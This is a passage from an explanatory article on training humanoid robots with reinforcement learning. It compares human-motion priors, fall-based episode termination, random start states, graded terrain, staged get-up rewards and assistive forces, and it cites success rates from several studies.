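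Shao and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a statistical measure of how far the robot's movements are from human ones, where a lower score means more human-like movement.

| Method | Distance from training recordings | Distance from new recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AMP | 0.170 | 0.308 |
| ASE | 0.292 | 0.409 |
| Full method | 0.226 | 0.554 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.328 | 0.575 |
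| Full method without the suggested code | 0.234 | 0.582 |
| LATENT | 0.231 | 0.603 |

Compared with recordings not used in training, AMP moved most like a person and ASE came second, but these two methods had the worst results at trapping. LATENT and the version without the suggested code looked more human than plain reinforcement learning when compared with the training recordings, but slightly less human when compared with the new ones. Part of their apparent human-likeness may therefore be a resemblance to particular training clips.

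An agent can also succeed at its task while moving badly, and its success rate won't show this. When Han and colleagues removed the human gait prior from a simulated walking robot, it still crossed stairs, boxes and flat ground with a 100% success rate. But they observed that robots without the prior tended to use unstable, rapidly oscillating movements.

### Do priors rule out better solutions?

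A robot that copies only people might never discover some of the movements its own body can make. *Agility Meets Stability* (2025) notes that human recordings carry the biases of human movement and include few examples of difficult balancing or of movements specific to robots. It therefore adds computer-generated movements that a physics check has shown to be feasible.

Some evidence suggests that a prior can restrict the agent. ASE's motor module did worse than training from scratch on most tasks, and Haarnoja and colleagues' small robot found its own way of turning. But a low score with a prior doesn't show that the prior caused it unless another agent does better on the same reward without the prior. Shao and colleagues' plain agent did so for trapping, but the cause is still uncertain because a version that kept the prior did even better.

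Supporters of priors reply that the freedom to find unfamiliar solutions is little use if the agent never learns the task, as with dribbling, or learns it in a way that would break a robot. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), about an unusually top-heavy humanoid, argues that plain reinforcement learning typically needs extensive reward shaping and often produces unnatural movement. DeepMind warns that jittery movements can damage a robot or its surroundings, or at least drain its battery.

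These studies hardly test the argument about hardware, though it is plausible. Han and colleagues worked only in simulation and inferred better energy efficiency from a total reward about 10% higher, but part of that increase may come from the reward for following the gait. Shao and colleagues report real-robot results only for their own full method, as do Zhong and colleagues. *ADP* (2026) compares two priors on a real G1 while someone pushes it, but presents this as a demonstration rather than a measurement and doesn't include a robot without a prior.

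Haarnoja and colleagues' results show that human recordings aren't always necessary on hardware, although their robot was very light and a 35-kilogram robot has less room for error. The designer may be able to prevent some damaging movements with direct penalties, such as their penalty on knee torque, without also discouraging every movement a person wouldn't make.

To test whether a prior is restricting a trained agent, a designer could lower the prior's weight and continue training. If the task return rises and the robot still moves safely, the prior was too strong. If the robot starts to fall, as Syarubany and colleagues' robots did when shooting counted for more, it still needs the prior. This test can't find a very different solution that small changes would never reach, so a few runs from scratch are also useful where practical.

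## Other ways of avoiding the same bad solutions

Many simulated bodies have learned to run, flip and get up without a behaviour prior in their objective. Their designers instead changed where episodes start and end, what the ground looks like, how the reward builds up, or how much experience the agent gets. Some of these methods still use recorded human movement, but only in the reward or the starting poses.

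### Ending episodes at a fall

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy short recordings of human movement, such as a walk or a backflip. The reward at each step depended on how closely the character matched the recording. An episode ended as soon as a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground, and the character received no reward for the remaining time.

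This rule makes rolling worthless, because a rolling body touches the ground almost at once. In the crawling example, the gradient favoured walking only once more than 30% of attempts succeeded. If crawling ends the episode and earns no reward, the gradient favours walking even when only 5% of attempts succeed, so the agent keeps practising. Standing still can remain a local optimum, though.

Ending episodes early also keeps unhelpful data out of training. Suppose an untrained agent falls after one second of a 20-second episode and can't get up. If the episode continues, 95% of the agent's experience comes from struggling on the ground, and much of the network's capacity goes to learning about that.

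Peng and colleagues tested this rule and one that started each episode at a random point in the recording. The table shows the trained characters' average return as a share of the maximum possible.

| Movement | Both rules | Fixed starting pose | No ending at falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
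| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without the rule about falls, scores for the three acrobatic movements dropped by more than half. Peng and colleagues describe a local optimum in which the character falls over and mimes the movement on the ground. This may earn reward because joint angles and joint speeds make up 75% of the total, and a character lying on its back can still match many of them. The rule made almost no difference to walking, perhaps because walking is easy to learn from such a detailed reward. Most of these results come from a single training run.

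A designer can't use this rule if the task includes getting up. An agent that starts on the ground would end its episode immediately, and one that starts upright would never experience what comes after a fall. This is why Haarnoja and colleagues' football robot had to learn to get up separately.

Another solution is to train separate policies and switch between them. Peng and colleagues did this with eight skills, including flips and two ways of getting up. Each skill had its own critic, which predicted how well the skill would go from the character's current position. The probability of choosing a skill was proportional to

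exp(V / 0.3)

where V is the critic's prediction, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the prediction is 0.8 for getting up and −0.4 for a backflip, the character is about 55 times as likely to get up. After a fall, the right get-up skill took over without any scripted rule. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) instead adds recovery rewards that apply only while an indicator shows that the robot needs to recover.

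Ending an episode when the character falls doesn't tell the agent how to do its task. Peng and colleagues trained one character to hit a target with a ball, without a recording to copy. It ran to the target carrying the ball and succeeded in 93% of trials, while a character that also had to imitate a baseball pitch succeeded in 75%. Running was a good solution to the stated task, so this is a fault in the reward rather than a local optimum. When the task was to kick a target, imitating a recording raised success from 55% to 99%.

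### Starting partway through a movement

A character that always starts a backflip from standing has to learn the jump before it can practise the landing. Until it can land, jumping earns less reward than staying on its feet, so training discourages the jump. It also never experiences the later part of the flip, where it could earn more.

If episodes start at random points in the recording, some begin in mid-air with the flip nearly complete. The character can then learn the landing first, which makes the earlier parts of the flip worth attempting. Random starts also bring training closer to one of the conditions in Agarwal and colleagues' proof, that episodes can start in any state.

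This matters more than the scores in the table suggest. With a fixed starting pose, the backflip's score fell only from 0.791 to 0.730, but the character never learned to flip and instead made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. A designer looking only at the return could easily miss this degenerate local optimum.

The method needs a recording, and it needs a simulator that can place the body in any pose at the right speed, because a physical robot can't start an episode upside down in the air.

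### Varied terrain and graded difficulty

On flat ground, an awkward gait may earn nearly as much reward as a good one. Obstacles can increase the difference, because a shuffling walker gets stuck at the first hurdle. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* tested this idea by training three simulated bodies, with a reward mainly for forward speed, on courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and platforms. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn as the courses required, without being rewarded for these skills directly. A two-legged walker that could move only in a vertical plane learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself.

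The agent still has to clear its first hurdle by chance, which is very unlikely if all the hurdles are tall. In one experiment, some courses mixed low and tall hurdles at random, while others started with low hurdles that gradually got taller. The walker trained on the graded courses improved faster on both the low-hurdle and the tall-hurdle test courses. The graded courses didn't need adjusting during training, because an agent that couldn't clear the low hurdles never reached the tall ones. The comparison shows one representative policy for each kind of course, so it gives little evidence of how reliable the effect is.

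A termination rule, not the terrain, kept the humanoid in this study from rolling. Its episodes ended when its head came too close to its feet or, in another version, within 1.1 metres of the ground. The reward also discouraged standing still. Before penalties for effort, the humanoid earned about 1 per step for moving forward at 1 metre per second, about 50 times the 0.02 per step it earned for not falling. For Haarnoja and colleagues' football robot, walking towards the ball at that speed would have earned only 7.5 times as much as standing upright.

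The reward depended on posture as well as running forward. The two-legged walker lost reward if its torso wasn't about 1.2 metres above its feet, and lost another 10 per step if the torso sank below 0.3 metres.

The humanoid often moved strangely, and Peng and colleagues cite the study as an example of unnecessary upper-body movement, peculiar gaits and unrealistic posture. The reward for forward speed doesn't specify what the arms should do, so waving them has little downside beyond the effort. Training on varied terrain can make a gait more robust without making it look human.

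### Staged rewards for getting up

Getting up is hard to reward because it often requires movements that look like lost progress. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the torso may have to tilt down for several seconds before it can rise. A reward for an upright torso would discourage this at first.

In *From Rolling Over to Walking*, Meng and Xiao (2023) divided the task into six skills that human infants learn: rolling over, kneeling, crouching, crawling, standing and walking. They trained a simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot with 32 joints, starting from lying on its back. Each skill has its own reward and a passing score, and the robot earns nothing for the next skill until it exceeds that score. They then multiply the next skill's reward by the largest margin by which the robot has exceeded the passing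 score so far in the episode. For example, if the passing score for rolling over is 2 and the robot's best score is 5, its reward for kneeling is tripled.

The achievement never falls during an episode, so a robot that has rolled over can leave that position to try kneeling without losing what it has unlocked. But with potential-based shaping, it would lose reward whenever it returned to a less promising position.

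The arrangement of the skills mattered a lot, as Meng and Xiao found when they tried simpler rewards.

| Reward | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| A single reward | To sit |
| All rewards added together | To sit and slide forward by swinging its legs |
| Skills in a single chain | To move like a gorilla |
| Skills in a branching tree | To lie face down |
| Skills in a graph with several routes | To get up and walk |

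Training with the full graph took about 2 billion steps, or 100 minutes on one graphics processor. The staged reward wasn't enough by itself. Meng and Xiao also limited the strength of the joints at the start of each episode, and without this limit most agents couldn't roll over. Without a set of rhythmic input signals, the robot never got past kneeling and crouching. Meng and Xiao tested the method only in simulation.

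Each episode started on the ground, so the robot had to repeat the early skills every time and couldn't forget them. Training on one skill after another may work less well. In the student report *Learning to Walk Like Humans Do*, Espinosa Dice (2025) trained a simulated humanoid on a sequence of tasks, from lying face down to standing, and found that little of what it learned in one task carried over to the next.

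### Helping the robot up

A designer can also make early attempts succeed more often. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied an upward force of 200 newtons to a simulated Unitree G1 once its trunk was nearly vertical. This supported about 58% of the 35-kilogram robot's weight. They reduced the force by 20 newtons each time the robot ended an episode with its head high enough, until it could stand up unaided.

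Like practice in the crawling example, the force raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Without it, the robot got up only from a raised platform that supported its trunk, and failed from flat ground, from a slope and from leaning against a wall. An extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states was a poor substitute, as the robot still never got up from the slope or the wall.

Huang and colleagues also divided the movement into three stages, separated at body heights of 45 and 65 centimetres, and switched on different rewards in each. They sorted the rewards into four groups and gave each group its own critic. The algorithm put the groups' signals on a common scale before combining them, so that a group with large rewards couldn't dominate the others. With a single critic and the same rewards, the robot never stood up in any of the four settings. With separate critics, it succeeded 99.5%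 of the time on flat ground and at least 94% of the time in the other settings. The real robot stood up in all 20 trials.

He et al. split the training into two runs. The first put no limits on how fast or violently the robot could move, and it learned to get up in less than a second. They then slowed this movement down eightfold. In the second run, a new policy earned reward for following the slow version, in effect a demonstration produced by the robot itself, while obeying strict limits on speed and force. This resembles a drill prior, because one trained policy guides another, but the new policy follows a single movement instead of a distribution over actions.

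The final policy got up from lying on its back in 95.3% of simulated trials. When He and colleagues applied all the rewards and limits from the start, the robot failed to learn the task. They attribute this to the strict limits, which make it hard to discover any way of getting up. On the real robot, their policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials across six kinds of ground, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's scripted routine.

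He and colleagues also tested the rewards from *Learning to Get Up* (2022), an earlier method for animated characters. The success rate was almost as high, at 92.6%, but the commands were nearly ten times as jerky and the robot kept jumping after it got up. They acknowledge that their own reward also allows reward hacking, and that their robot sometimes raises its hands unnaturally to keep its balance.

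Both of these controllers only bring the robot to a standing position, which would not be enough for a footballer. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) argues that recovery should also include resuming the interrupted task.

### More experience and faster algorithms

Some of these failures might disappear if the agent had more experience. *FastTD3* (2025) runs many simulations in parallel and learns from large batches of data. It solves tasks that earlier algorithms took tens of hours to learn or didn't learn at all. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) extends the approach to controlling all of a humanoid's joints on rough ground, with strong pushes every one to three seconds. One of its two algorithms also rewards the agent for varied behaviour, which makes exploration easier under these conditions.

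Both algorithms can learn from stored experience as well as from new experience generated by the current policy. A rare success can therefore contribute to many updates, which might help an agent that has almost stopped attempting to walk.

More parallel experience could in principle change which solution an agent reaches, as well as how soon it reaches it. In the crawling example, the agent made only about 1,260 of the 10,000 attempts at walking that it needed, and running it for ten times as long would achieve almost nothing. With ten times as much experience per update, however, it would make 5,000 attempts before the first update, 3,333 before the second and 2,000 before the third. By then walking would succeed just over 30% of the time, and training would soon start to favour it.

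The example probably overstates the benefit. In it, skill grows with every attempt, but a real network improves only when it updates, so ten times as many attempts between updates would bring less than ten times as much skill. Parallel robots also usually share one policy, so once that policy has settled on rolling, thousands of robots will mostly try variations on rolling.

The get-up experiments suggest that a large amount of experience is not enough on its own. Huang and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once, but with a single critic the success rate was still zero. The single-stage version tested by He and colleagues failed after about 5 billion steps. Reorganising the training solved the problem in both cases, though neither study rules out that longer training or a different algorithm would also have worked.

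Large-scale training also hasn't removed the need for hand-made rewards. Huang and colleagues' robot had 27 reward terms, for details such as the angle of its shins and the distance between its feet. When they removed the group of terms for style, the robot still got up from flat ground 99.2% of the time but never when it started against the wall. *REACH* (2026), which trains a humanoid to crawl through confined spaces, uses nine hand-weighted terms for crawling alone. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* notes that researchers don't agree on which terms a walking robot needs.

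Some recent work tries to reduce how much the designer must specify. *APEX* (2026) defines success at standing up by just two conditions: the head is high enough, and the centre of mass is close to the midpoint between the feet. The designer still has to choose these measurements for each manoeuvre.

### What each method needs from the designer

None of these studies compares its method with drill priors on the same task, so their success rates don't show which approach is best. The studies do show that designers can prevent rolling and standing still without a prior, usually by supplying some other kind of guidance.

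Designers can also combine the methods, as Haarnoja and colleagues did by ending episodes when the agent fell in one stage of training and using priors in the next. Population-based training can automate some of the tuning, but designers still have to provide the rewards and tasks.

| Method | What the designer provides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ending episodes at a fall | A rule that detects falls | The agent can't learn to get up |
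| Starting partway through a movement | A recording and a simulator that can start in any pose | Impractical on a physical robot |
| Graded terrain | A generator of courses from easy to hard | Movements may look strange |
| Staged rewards | Stages, passing scores and many reward terms | A poor arrangement creates new traps |
| A helping force | A force and a rule for reducing it | The designer must know where the agent gets stuck |
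| Discovering a movement, then tracking it | Two sets of rewards and two training runs | The first movement may be unsuitable for a real robot |
| Large-scale simulation | A fast simulator and computing power | Still depends on the reward |
| Drill priors | Several drills, each with its own rewards, and computing power to train the experts | The drills must include the right movements |
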